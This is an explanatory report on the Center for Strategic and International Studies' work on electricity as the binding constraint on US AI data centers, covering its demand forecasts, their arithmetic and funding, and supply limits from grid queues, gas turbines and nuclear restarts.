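# CSIS on the electricity needs of AI data centers, 2024 to 2025

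## The CSIS program, its reports and the terms they use

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a think tank in Washington, DC. In March 2025 its Energy Security and Climate Change Program published a paper on the premise that electricity supply was "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, and therefore on the US lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Economists call a constraint binding when it is what actually limits growth. If electricity is the binding constraint, a company that buys more chips can't do more computing until it finds the power to run them.

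McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, supported the premise mainly by pointing out that data-center developers were choosing sites by how soon they could get electricity and giving much less weight to its price. They also wrote that hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers, lacked the power to run all the chips they already owned. They gave no figure for the shortfall.

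Joseph Majkut, a climate scientist by training, directs the program. Cy McGeady, then a fellow there, had been the sole author of its 2024 papers on electricity demand. The other two authors came from outside the program: Barath Harithas from CSIS's Economics Program, and Karl Smith, an economic policy consultant who specializes in AI. Leslie Abrahams, the program's deputy director, did not write either of its March 2025 papers, but her CSIS profile lists her as co-author, with Majkut, of a September 2025 report on the use of AI in running the grid.

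### Power, energy and the right to connect

The papers measure electricity in two units. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), measures power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer draws it. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount used over a period of time. A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh, as much as 876,000 households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. In *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, Majkut (2025) puts the Hoover Dam and a large nuclear reactor at about 1 GW each and a large gas turbine at half that. He writes that a large data center in 2025 drew 100 to 200 MW and that the big AI companies were considering clusters of 1 to 2 GW within a couple of years.

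The difference between the units matters because engineers have to size a grid for the hour of highest demand. Americans use roughly 4,000 TWh a year, an average of about 457 GW, but demand peaked at 745 GW in 2024. A city adds to that peak, then uses less power at night. Data centers run nearly all day because of their costs, which Majkut puts at roughly 80 percent for chips, 15 percent for the building and 5 percent for power. An owner therefore loses far more by leaving the chips idle than by running them through the night. As a result, a gigawatt of data centers adds close to a gigawatt to both peak and average demand.

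The program uses "speed-to-power" to mean how soon a proposed site can get its electricity. To connect a data center, a developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a specific site. The utility then models whether its lines, substations and power plants could carry the extra load when demand is highest. If they could not, the developer waits until someone builds the missing infrastructure. New power plants need their own studies and approvals before they can join the grid, which can prolong the data center's wait.

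Under the Federal Power Act, states regulate retail rates and utilities' investment in power plants, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. A large data center involves both authorities because it typically buys power from a state-regulated utility but also adds load to interstate transmission lines and affects wholesale prices. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called this a "jurisdictional dilemma". It argued that only the federal government could pursue a national lead in AI, but that states made most of the decisions about electricity supply. It recommended keeping this division of authority and giving state officials better options.

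Officials were still arguing over the boundary in late 2026. In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for data centers but did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers*. One of those operators, PJM, runs the grid in Washington, DC, and 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, including the area of Northern Virginia where data centers are located. PJM wanted to be able to curtail large customers that had no new generation to match their demand. In October, FERC found that this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators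 file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### The 2024 papers and the risk of building too little

The program began making its argument before AI was its main subject. At its webinar on rising demand on February 28, 2024, McGeady said that the risks of underbuilding outweighed those of overbuilding, as Weeks (2024) reported for S&P Global. McGeady then described the history of demand in a CSIS newsletter, *Electric Demand Growth and a New Strategic Lens*. Americans used 300 TWh of electricity in 1950, 1,390 in 1970 and 2,830 in 1990, so use grew about 8 percent a year in the first two decades and 3.6 percent in the next two. The newsletter puts growth since 2000 at 1 percent a year, but the totals McGeady gave at the webinar, about 3,500 TWh in 2000 and 4,000 in 2023, imply 0.6 percent. Utilities had adapted to slow growth by keeping little surplus capacity and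 passing the savings on to customers.

McGeady set out his view more fully in CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth*, published on May 20, 2024. He argued that AI, the return of manufacturing and electrification (the replacement of fuel-burning cars, heaters and industrial equipment with electric ones) would together end decades of flat electricity demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, expected winter peak demand to rise 78 GW in ten years, up from about 40 GW in its forecast two years earlier. McGeady advised some skepticism about such numbers, because one customer may be talking to several utilities about a single project.

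McGeady's conclusion from the forecasts depends on how utilities behave. They delay any large customer they cannot reliably serve, so a surge of requests creates a queue and need not cause blackouts. Demand then grows only as fast as the grid allows. The factories and data centers that give up waiting do not appear in the consumption statistics, which makes the loss easy to overlook. McGeady considered overbuilding both unlikely and forgivable, since one decade's surplus is "a resource gift for the next". He cited the transmission system of the 1940s, 50s and 60s, which continued to serve new industries and cities long after its planners were gone.

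That precedent applies well to transmission, where McGeady thought the point held best, but less well to power plants. A high-voltage line can serve other customers later, but a gas plant built for a data center that never opens ages while it sits idle, and somebody has to pay for it in the meantime. McGeady accepted that "all investment eventually lands on a ratepayer bill", ratepayers being the households and businesses that fund the grid. The case for building too much rather than too little therefore depends on new demand arriving reasonably soon, which is harder to judge because of the duplicate requests he warned about.

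The program's account of past blackouts also shifted. In May 2024 McGeady blamed the Texas blackouts during Winter Storm Uri in 2021 chiefly on gas supply and power plants that were poorly protected against the cold. The March 2025 paper lists the storm as an example of narrow capacity margins causing failures. Both explanations can be true, but McGeady's gives little support to the idea that Texas had built too little generating capacity.

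### The "commanding heights"

In October 2024 McGeady recast the argument as one about national strategy. CSIS's *Powering the Commanding Heights* takes its title from an old phrase for the industries that dominate an economy, which he applied to semiconductors, AI and batteries. All three use a great deal of electricity. He argued that a country that wants to lead in them needs power on a very large scale at competitive prices, so the United States should organize its energy strategy around electricity, as it once did around imported oil. He expected the amount of electricity used per dollar of US output, which had been falling for decades, to level off and perhaps rise.

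The brief covers each industry in turn. TSMC's chipmaking site in Arizona would draw 1,200 MW when complete, or about 10 TWh a year, nearly as much as the 11 TWh that the whole US chip industry used in 2018. Electric vehicles used almost 8 TWh in 2023. In the modeling McGeady cites, electrified transport uses 60 TWh by 2030 even if drivers are slow to switch. For data centers, he collected forecasts of added annual use ranging from 60 TWh by 2026 to 650 TWh by 2030.

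Two of these figures need correcting. The 650 TWh figure comes from Goldman Sachs and appears alongside US forecasts, but the program's March 2025 table describes the Goldman forecast as global, rising from 400 to 1,040 TWh. The top of the brief's range therefore appears to be a worldwide number. For batteries, McGeady multiplied 1,000 gigawatt-hours of yearly output by 44 units of energy per unit of battery capacity to get 44 TWh. He called this 0.68 percent of US electricity use, but it is 1.1 percent of his own national total of 4,000 TWh. He also treated all of that energy as electricity, although he notes that battery factories burn natural gas too.

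Neither error undermines McGeady's thesis, which he designed to hold even if he was wrong about any one sector. He admitted that nobody knew how fast AI would become more efficient or how many people would buy electric cars. But he argued that a strong result in one industry could easily offset a weak one in another, so federal policymakers could plan on growth even while its size was uncertain. This argument works best if the sectors rise and fall independently, but they are partly linked. AI companies are major buyers of advanced chips, so a slump in AI would probably slow some of the chip plants too. Battery factories similarly depend on sales of electric cars.

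McGeady also pointed out that the basic data were poor. The International Energy Agency estimated that US data centers had used about 200 TWh in 2022, while the Boston Consulting Group estimated 130 TWh. No authoritative figure existed because the US Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, did not collect one. He called this a "glaring gap" that would be easy to close. Two months later Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, published an estimate of 176 TWh for 2023, which is 4.4 percent of US demand and equivalent to a steady draw of 20 GW. The program adopted this estimate, though it could not replace a survey of what data centers actually consume.

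### March 2025: AI at the center

The *Bottleneck* paper and its companion on demand, CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, both came out on March 3, 2025, according to Majkut. In *Bottleneck*, chip factories, batteries and electric cars now took up a paragraph or two, and AI was the reason given for everything else. Smith, the companion's first author, and his three colleagues asked whether a lack of money, chips or electricity would stop the growth of generative AI before 2030. They judged money and chips manageable and electricity the most serious obstacle, with demand reaching 84 GW in their highest scenario.

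The two papers support the central claim in different ways. The model covers the years to 2030 and can show that power is likely to become the tightest limit if growth continues. The separate claim that power was already the tightest limit in early 2025 rests on the waiting times and what developers were doing about them. The program was also less sure about chips than its headline suggests. The same four authors and Navin Girishankar, who heads the wider department, wrote *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, an undated CSIS summary for the White House officials preparing an AI action plan. They wrote that the upper estimate of chip supply assumed "frictionless scaling across every stage of the semiconductor supply chain", but they still ranked electricity as by far the most pressing need.

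Majkut repeated the claim later in 2025 in a chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, which calls electricity the "primary bottleneck" and again discusses manufacturing and climate policy alongside AI. CSIS's profile of Majkut also lists a September 2026 commentary that focuses on the uncertainty, presenting long-distance transmission as a hedge against "uncertain large loads".

### Who paid for the work

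OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded both March 2025 papers, and each thanks it for "generous support". The summary for the White House lists both OpenAI and general funding to the department. The October 2024 brief and a CSIS conference on the same theme that December both credit the Clean Grid Initiative and general funding. The May 2024 commentary lists no funder. The Clean Grid Initiative also published *Strategic Industries Surging*, in which Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich (2024) found that the five-year forecast of load growth had risen from 23 to 128 GW in two years. Rob Gramlich also spoke at the program's February webinar and December conference.

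None of this shows that a funder changed a finding. McGeady was warning about underbuilding a year before the papers that OpenAI supported, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But OpenAI needs a great deal of electricity and would benefit from the faster permits for power projects and federal money for the grid that the March papers recommend. The papers also use the company's plans as evidence. Smith and his colleagues cited Stargate, a $500 billion building program that OpenAI leads, to argue that more efficient AI models would not reduce the demand for data centers.

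## How CSIS estimated AI power demand through 2030

The forecast behind the March 2025 papers comes from CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, in which Karl Smith and his colleagues projected how much companies would invest in US data centers for generative AI. They then worked out how many chips that money would buy and how much power the chips would need. In their highest scenario, demand rises from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030, which is about as much as the main Texas grid supplies at its peak.

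The three scenarios differ in how long the investment boom that followed ChatGPT lasts. In the shortest, modeled on the dot-com boom, rapid growth lasts two years and was already ending when the paper came out. In the second, modeled on the spread of personal computers, growth lasts five years, until 2028, and AI overhauls industries such as software and media but changes the rest of the economy only modestly. In the longest, modeled on the Second Industrial Revolution of 1870 to 1914, growth lasts eight or more years and spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030.

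The scenarios in CSIS's summary for the White House range from 40 to 90 GW. In November 2025, Majkut gave a range of 50 to 84 GW. None of the scenarios includes a crash, and even the lowest, which assumes that the surge was nearly over, is at least ten times the 2024 level.

### From dollars to megawatts

Karl Smith's team extended investment trends from US census data for 2014 to 2024, then divided each year's spending by the cost of a megawatt of data center:

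Cost per megawatt = (H100 equivalents per megawatt × price of each) + building, cooling and installation

An H100 equivalent is the amount of computing that one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when CSIS wrote, can do. Newer chips do more computing per dollar and per watt, so an H100 equivalent gets cheaper and needs less power over time. CSIS assumed that its price falls 48 percent a year and its power use 28 percent, so the megawatts added each year rise from 3,000 in 2024 to 39,000 in 2030. To account for older chips going out of use, CSIS applied five-year straight-line depreciation, which removes a fifth of each year's purchases annually. The resulting total for 2030 is 84,000 MW.

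At 249 watts each, 39,000 MW would run 157 million H100 equivalents in 2030, close to the paper's figure of 159 million. For 2024, 3,000 MW at 1,400 watts each would run 2.1 million, but the paper's figure is 2.9 million, which is how many the full 4,000 MW then in operation would run. The paper seems to compare all the chips running in 2024 with a single year's purchases in 2030.

The rates are also off. A fall from 1,400 to 249 watts in six years is 25 percent a year, not 28. At 28 percent the figure would reach 195 watts, and the same chips would need 31 GW instead of 39. Continuous compounding may explain most of this gap, since a continuous rate of 28 percent gives 261 watts. It can't explain the assumption that costs fall 48 percent a year. CSIS based that on an estimate by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress that performance per dollar triples roughly every two years,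 which works out to a 42 percent annual fall in costs. Correcting either rate makes a megawatt more expensive and so lowers the demand forecast.

The price of computation may also fall much more slowly. Fist and Datta counted better algorithms as well as better hardware. Better algorithms get more work out of a chip but don't let a company buy more chips with the same budget. For hardware alone, the paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that the cost of a computation halves every 2.5 years, or falls 24 percent a year. Power use per computation falls about as fast, so the cost of the chips that draw a megawatt would hardly change.

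The forecast depends on a large drop in the cost of each megawatt added. Majkut puts US investment in AI data centers at about $125 billion in 2024, or $42 million per megawatt added. The White House summary puts annual spending at about $500 billion or more by the end of the decade, or roughly $13 million per megawatt. If a megawatt still cost $42 million in 2030, $500 billion would pay for 12 GW that year instead of 39 GW.

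CSIS's use of straight-line depreciation for old chips lowers its estimate for 2030. Straight-line depreciation is a way to estimate value, but a four-year-old chip can draw as much power as it did when new. If yearly additions grow at a steady rate, straight-line depreciation gives a 2030 total of about 75 GW, while counting every chip at full power for five years gives about 99 GW.

The efficiency assumption has held up well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the power of OpenAI's computing fleet rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and estimates that its computing grew from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents over the same period. Power per H100 equivalent therefore fell by about 24 percent a year, from about 1,940 to 1,120 watts, although the 2023 power figure is heavily rounded.

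### How capacity becomes consumption

Data centers with 80 GW of capacity would use 701 TWh a year if they ran at full capacity all year. The White House summary gives a figure of "well over 400 TWh", which implies that they run at somewhat more than 57 percent of capacity. McGeady and colleagues wrote that "over 80 GW" of data centers under development could use over 800 TWh, but that would take at least 91 GW running at full capacity. Their figure may come from their table of projects, which uses data from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centers. The table shows US capacity rising by 92 GW, from 32 GW in 2024 to 124 GW in 2030, and 92 GW running at full capacity all year would use 806 TWh.

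Research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supports the lower total. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a June 2026 update, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated that data centers use only about half the capacity of their grid connections, because operators need backup equipment and time for maintenance. The evidence is limited, but it qualifies the program's description of data centers as drawing close to their maximum power around the clock.

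The companion paper, by McGeady and colleagues, mixes average draw and capacity in one comparison. It lists Berkeley's earlier forecast as a rise from 20 GW in 2023 to between 74 and 132 GW in 2028. The 20 GW is average draw, but the 2028 figures are capacity, since they match Berkeley's forecast of 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity only if data centers use about half of that capacity. The comparable figure for 2023 is 40 GW, which *The AI Power Surge* uses. Berkeley therefore expected capacity to grow to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its 2023 level, while the companion paper's table implies 3.7 to 6.6 times.

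CSIS also left out the scenarios when it reused the 84 GW figure. The companion's table lists 84 GW as the CSIS forecast for AI data centers. *AI for the Grid*, the program's September 2025 report, gives the CSIS forecast as a rise from 4 to 84 GW in "data center electricity demand", without specifying that it covers only AI. All US data centers drew an average of 20 GW in 2023, so the 4 GW starting point can't cover the whole industry. Two months after the report, Majkut again included the range and specified that the forecast was for AI.

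### Rival forecasts and the position in late 2026

Berkeley's researchers base their estimate on equipment instead of investment. They take shipments of servers and chips, estimate how much electricity each machine uses, and add the electricity used for cooling. Their 2026 update estimates that all US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Rhodium Group, a research firm, has a similar baseline of 10 percent and a high case of 14 percent.

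AI servers account for 55 percent of Berkeley's 2030 total, or about 405 TWh with their share of cooling. That equals a constant demand of 46 GW, or 93 GW of connection capacity at half use. The top CSIS case of 84 GW is therefore reasonable as an estimate of connection capacity, but it is nearly twice Berkeley's figure if all 84 GW runs constantly.

The companion's table includes a far higher RAND forecast of 327 GW for AI worldwide in 2030. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022. If that share held, RAND's forecast would imply about 235 GW in the United States, almost three times the CSIS top case. The International Energy Agency's early 2025 forecast was about 430 TWh for all US data centers, a third below Berkeley's update. Berkeley's researchers attribute the gap to different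 assumptions about chip and server shipments, since the two methods are broadly similar.

| Forecast | What it covers | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, top case, March 2025 | US AI data centers | 84 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, February 2025 | All US data centers, active and planned | 124 GW |
| Smith and colleagues at Berkeley, June 2026 | All US data centers | 649 TWh, or 148 GW of connections |
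| RAND, as listed by McGeady and colleagues | AI data centers worldwide | 327 GW |

Other analysts were warier of the forecasts. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) examines headlines about "explosive" growth and separately considers future gains in computing efficiency. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, found "inherent bias" in data-center forecasts and argued that developers' business practices lead to overestimates. That criticism applies most directly to forecasts that add up proposed projects. The CSIS model avoids counting duplicate requests by starting from investment, but it has to assume that investors keep spending.

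BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that US data centers had reached 47 GW by the end of 2025, 16 percent more than it had forecast. In August 2026 it raised its forecast for 2030 by 52 percent, to 118 GW, Utility Dive reported. It was tracking more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt, though a year earlier it had considered that size large for a single project.

Power demand from AI alone was also close to the highest CSIS projection. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 4 to 84 GW would have put US demand at 6.6 GW by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide amounted to over 15 million H100 equivalents and needed more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The US share of 72 percent comes to a little over 7 GW, although some of those chips may not have been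 running yet. Most of the projected growth comes after 2027, so a close match in 2025 doesn't confirm the forecast.

### The DeepSeek objection

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American models with a fraction of the computing. This raised the possibility that the data centers in the forecast would be unnecessary. CSIS argued that people would find more uses for cheaper AI, so total demand for computing would keep rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use.

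Greater efficiency raises total electricity consumption only if use grows faster than efficiency. If each task needs a quarter of the electricity, people have to run more than four times as many tasks before total consumption rises. As evidence that use would grow enough, CSIS noted that AI companies were not cutting their building plans, but those plans reflect what the companies expected to sell, which may differ from what customers buy. CSIS's model can't test the claim either, because it takes spending as an input. When spending is fixed, a lower price for computing automatically means more chips and a higher power forecast.

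Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, argued the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025). He wrote that AI's technical efficiency was quadrupling roughly every year and warned that the country could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and power supplies.

Later evidence supports CSIS's view that demand would grow. Berkeley's Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 22 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and project a further 29 percent rise in 2026, because growth in computing has more than offset efficiency gains. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But the skeptics were partly right about the level of demand. Berkeley's estimate for 2024, 192 TWh,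 is at the low end of its earlier range, partly because companies had bought fewer chips, and servers answering users' requests sit idle more often, than it had assumed.

### Money, chips or power

CSIS judged the cost of AI data centers manageable by comparing it with what US businesses already spend on interest and depreciation. In its highest case, interest and depreciation on the data centers reach $430 billion in 2030. US businesses spent $5.2 trillion on both in 2023, and on past trends would spend $7.3 trillion in 2030 without the AI boom. CSIS adds that AI could cover its costs by making software engineers 42 percent more productive, since it expects their total wages to exceed $1 trillion. It equates this with hiring 40 percent fewer engineers for the same output, but a 42 percent productivity gain would allow a cut of only 30 percent. The comparison with business spending shows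 that the economy could bear the cost, but doesn't establish that AI companies would earn enough to pay it.

Spending has run well ahead of CSIS's model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $226 billion on capital projects in 2024 and say they expect to spend $755 billion in 2026. Those totals include projects abroad and some unrelated to AI, but CSIS's top case had US spending reaching around $500 billion only at the end of the decade. More of the money is now borrowed. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. A lack of funding had not stopped the buildout by then, but it was less safe to assume that funding would be available than it had been in early 2025.

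The figures gave weaker support to the view that chip supply was manageable. The White House summary says that production of leading chips would have to grow 72 to 96 percent a year, when estimates of possible growth ran from 30 to 100 percent. The top case therefore required growth near the upper limit every year. If the model's figure for 2024 purchases were 2.1 million H100 equivalents instead of 2.9 million, purchases would have to grow 104 percent a year, which is above the range. The paper also set aside the possibility of war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips.

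Chipmakers beat the most optimistic figure in CSIS's range. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 150 percent a year since 2024. Demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

Power was also a limit. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings near a power supply. Dawn's *The artificial intelligence revolution has a power problem* (2025) quoted him as saying that otherwise he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". This supports the program's claim that companies could not power all their chips, though Nadella was describing a construction problem as well as an electricity shortage.

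Two BloombergNEF forecasts for 2030, if both are right, also imply that companies will receive more chips than their sites can run. The base case is 118 GW, while the forecast based on expected chip deliveries is about 160 GW. BloombergNEF's analysts caution that more efficient building by developers could account for part of the 42 GW difference.

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity demand worldwide to double by 2030, with power production and grids barely keeping up (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The agency also lists shortages of memory chips and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. CSIS was right that electricity would hold back data centers, but the companion paper went too far in calling access to advanced chips "a secondary concern". In late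 2026 a developer could be short of electricity or chips, depending on its site and its place in the queue for chips.

A power shortage also limits computing less than the gigawatt figures suggest, because newer chips do more work for the same power. By CSIS's estimates, a gigawatt can power new chips equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s in 2024 and 4 million in 2030. A developer that waits two years for a connection can then install chips that do about 1.8 times as much work per gigawatt. The largest sites have kept growing despite the delays. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026. If AI data centers got only 42 GW, half the power in the top case, they could still do dozens of times as much computing in 2030 as in 2024.

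## Why supply lags: the grid, gas plants and nuclear deals

McGeady and colleagues described how slow access to electricity was affecting the AI industry in two places. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, new sites faced waits of up to seven years in early 2025. In Memphis, the AI company xAI rented gas generators small enough to transport by road instead of waiting for the grid.

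The longest wait for power was seven years, and CSIS gave no typical figure. A developer who joined the queue in March 2025 and waited seven years would get power in 2032, two years after the demand forecast ends. Companies kept building in Northern Virginia because of its fiber networks and closeness to users, and CSIS expected the region to have 20 GW or more of data centers by 2030. Data centers that only train models can go elsewhere. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data centers in the SemiAnalysis figures that CSIS used, had recently attracted projects of several gigawatts. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and colleagues, still reported waits of up to seven years in some regions in July 2026.

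Electricity from the generators in Memphis costs much more than electricity from a large gas plant on the grid. But power is only about 5 percent of a data center's costs, so tripling its price would raise the total by about 10 percent, much less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for years. This example shows why developers cared more about getting power quickly than about its price, though one company's choice can't establish how common the problem was.

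A data center that depends on a new power plant may also have to wait for the plant. CSIS put the median time between a plant's request to join the grid and the start of commercial operation at about five years.

### What a plant can deliver at peak

CSIS found that the effective capacity of US power plants had not grown since 2010 and might have shrunk, even though their maximum output had grown by 172 GW to 1,318 GW. Effective capacity counts only the share of each plant's maximum output that planners rely on when demand peaks. Solar panels produce nothing after dark, and gas plants sometimes lose their fuel supply in winter storms. McGeady and colleagues argued that the growth in maximum output was misleading because much of it came from wind and solar.

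PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, rates coal at 84 percent, so retiring 10 GW of coal plants removes 8.4 GW of effective capacity. Dividing 8.4 GW by another source's rating gives the amount of that source needed to replace it:

| Replacement | PJM rating | Needed to replace 10 GW of coal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95 percent | 8.8 GW |
| Gas | 78 percent | 10.8 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34 percent | 24.7 GW |
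| Solar | 13 percent | 64.6 GW |

These figures apply only to the peak. US coal plants ran at 42 percent of capacity in 2023. At that rate, 10 GW of coal produces about 37 TWh a year. If 65 GW of solar averaged a quarter of its maximum output, it would produce 142 TWh a year. A region that replaced the coal with the solar would have far more electricity over the year but no more at the peak.

CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, which McGeady and colleagues called a rough adjustment that gets the direction right. Solar is worth more where shortages come on summer afternoons than where they come on winter mornings. At a rating of 40 percent instead of 13, every 100 GW of solar would add another 27 GW of effective capacity, enough to turn a flat national trend into a rising one. The ratings are better evidence about PJM, whose grid serves Northern Virginia, than about Texas or California.

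McGeady and colleagues concluded from the flat trend that the country had effectively no spare capacity. Every new gigawatt of data centers would need a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region. Supplying the 84 GW in CSIS's highest forecast with gas alone would require about 108 GW of gas plants.

### Coal, solar and gas

Keeping old coal plants open is the quickest way to ease the shortage, because it requires no construction. These plants already serve other customers, whom utilities have to protect first, so when one closes, new plants have to replace it before they can supply data centers. As recently as 2023, forecasters expected 70 to 100 GW of the 188 GW coal fleet to retire by 2035. Keeping those plants open would preserve 59 to 84 GW of effective capacity.

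The relief from coal is temporary because about 70 percent of the fleet is at least 40 years old, and running the plants harder brings forward expensive repairs. CSIS expected retirements to speed up again in the mid-2030s, when utilities would have to replace the coal plants while supplying the data centers.

Solar is quick to build, and developers added a record 30 GW in 2024. By PJM's rating, however, that much solar provides only 3.9 GW at peak demand, about as much as 5 GW of gas plants. Batteries can store midday power for the evening, but they run down during a long cold spell. CSIS therefore expected utilities to combine solar, batteries and gas, with gas covering the peaks and solar reducing fuel costs.

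In 2024, Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centers, proposed to add 12 GW of solar, 6 GW of gas, 6 GW of offshore wind and 4.5 GW of storage by 2039. Under PJM's ratings, the gas would provide 4.7 GW of effective capacity and the solar 1.6 GW. Dominion can also import power, but CSIS expected the region to have 20 GW of data centers by 2030, nine years before the plan ends.

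Texas has built fastest, partly because its grid operator connects plants quickly and manages congestion on the lines afterward. In January 2025, its connection queue contained 153 GW of solar and 165 GW of storage, compared with 28 GW of gas, though many of these projects are speculative.

Gas plants were the main hope for covering the peaks, but manufacturers could not make turbines fast enough. GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens had orders stretching past 2028. A crew can build a gas plant in as little as a year, yet CSIS thought a developer who ordered a turbine in early 2025 was unlikely to have it running before 2030. Federal data showed nearly 30 GW of new gas plants due by 2030, and S&P counted more than 70 GW in all stages of planning. Even 70 GW would provide only 55 GW at peak, about two-thirds of CSIS's highest demand forecast. The country added over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001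 and 2005, so construction on that scale was possible once the equipment was available.

Some companies decided to build gas plants for their own data centers. As of March 2025, Meta planned two large ones for its 2 GW site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It was also buying 1.5 GW of solar, but at PJM's rating for solar, that would cover only 0.2 GW of the site's peak demand. ExxonMobil planned 1.5 GW of gas generation with carbon capture, probably in Texas, to supply off-grid data centers.

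By mid-2026 there were many more plans for power generated on the customer's own site, called behind-the-meter generation. Majkut and colleagues cited a count of 28 GW of such gas plants in development for data centers, nearly as much as all the new gas capacity in the federal data of early 2025. They also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that developers would build more than 40 GW of data centers powered this way. Many of the plants may never open, and some owners may later ask to join the grid. Even so, the number of companies planning their own supply is stronger evidence of slow grid access than xAI's generators were. On-site plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but those that need large turbines add to manufacturers' backlogs.

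### Nuclear restarts and new reactors

Nuclear plants have the highest reliability rating at peak demand but take the longest to build. Technology companies announced several nuclear deals in 2024, which would provide a total of 1.6 GW by the mid-2030s, according to *Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Demand Growth* (McGeady, 2024). By comparison, the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie had counted 51 GW of data centers announced since January 2023.

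McGeady listed three deals by size and date. The largest, at 835 MW, is Microsoft's agreement with Constellation, the country's biggest nuclear operator, to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The other two match Google's 500 MW agreement with Kairos Power and Amazon's 320 MW agreement with X-energy, both for small reactors of new designs. Comparing signed deals with announced data centers exaggerates the gap, since developers won't build everything they announce. But even if they built only a quarter of the announced 51 GW, those data centers would need nearly eight times as much power as the three deals would supply.

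The restarted plants should come online first. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion to bring back three closed plants with a combined 2.25 GW, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it. All three plants closed largely because their electricity cost too much, so their revival is a sign of how far the market has changed.

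Palisades, an 805 MW plant in Michigan, is the furthest along, but it is more than a year behind the earliest date CSIS gave, October 2025. Its owner, Holtec, had to stop loading fuel in September 2026 after a fuel assembly tilted. In late October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the plant might restart as soon as the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). On November 30 the fuel was in place, but the reactor was still in cold shutdown (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

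Constellation now expects to restart the Three Mile Island reactor, renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, in 2027, a year earlier than CSIS expected. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported in September that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found no significant environmental impact, though Constellation had also asked it for changes to the plant's license. In June FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Crane needed a way around the grid connection queue even though the reactor is returning to its old site.

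When CSIS wrote, a restart of Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant of about 600 MW in Iowa, was only under consideration. Its owner, NextEra, is now going ahead with the restart, supported by a federal loan and a contract with Google. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that restarts need more spending on safety, because most US reactors were designed for the natural disasters of an earlier period. A severe windstorm damaged Duane Arnold in 2020 and closed it two months earlier than planned.

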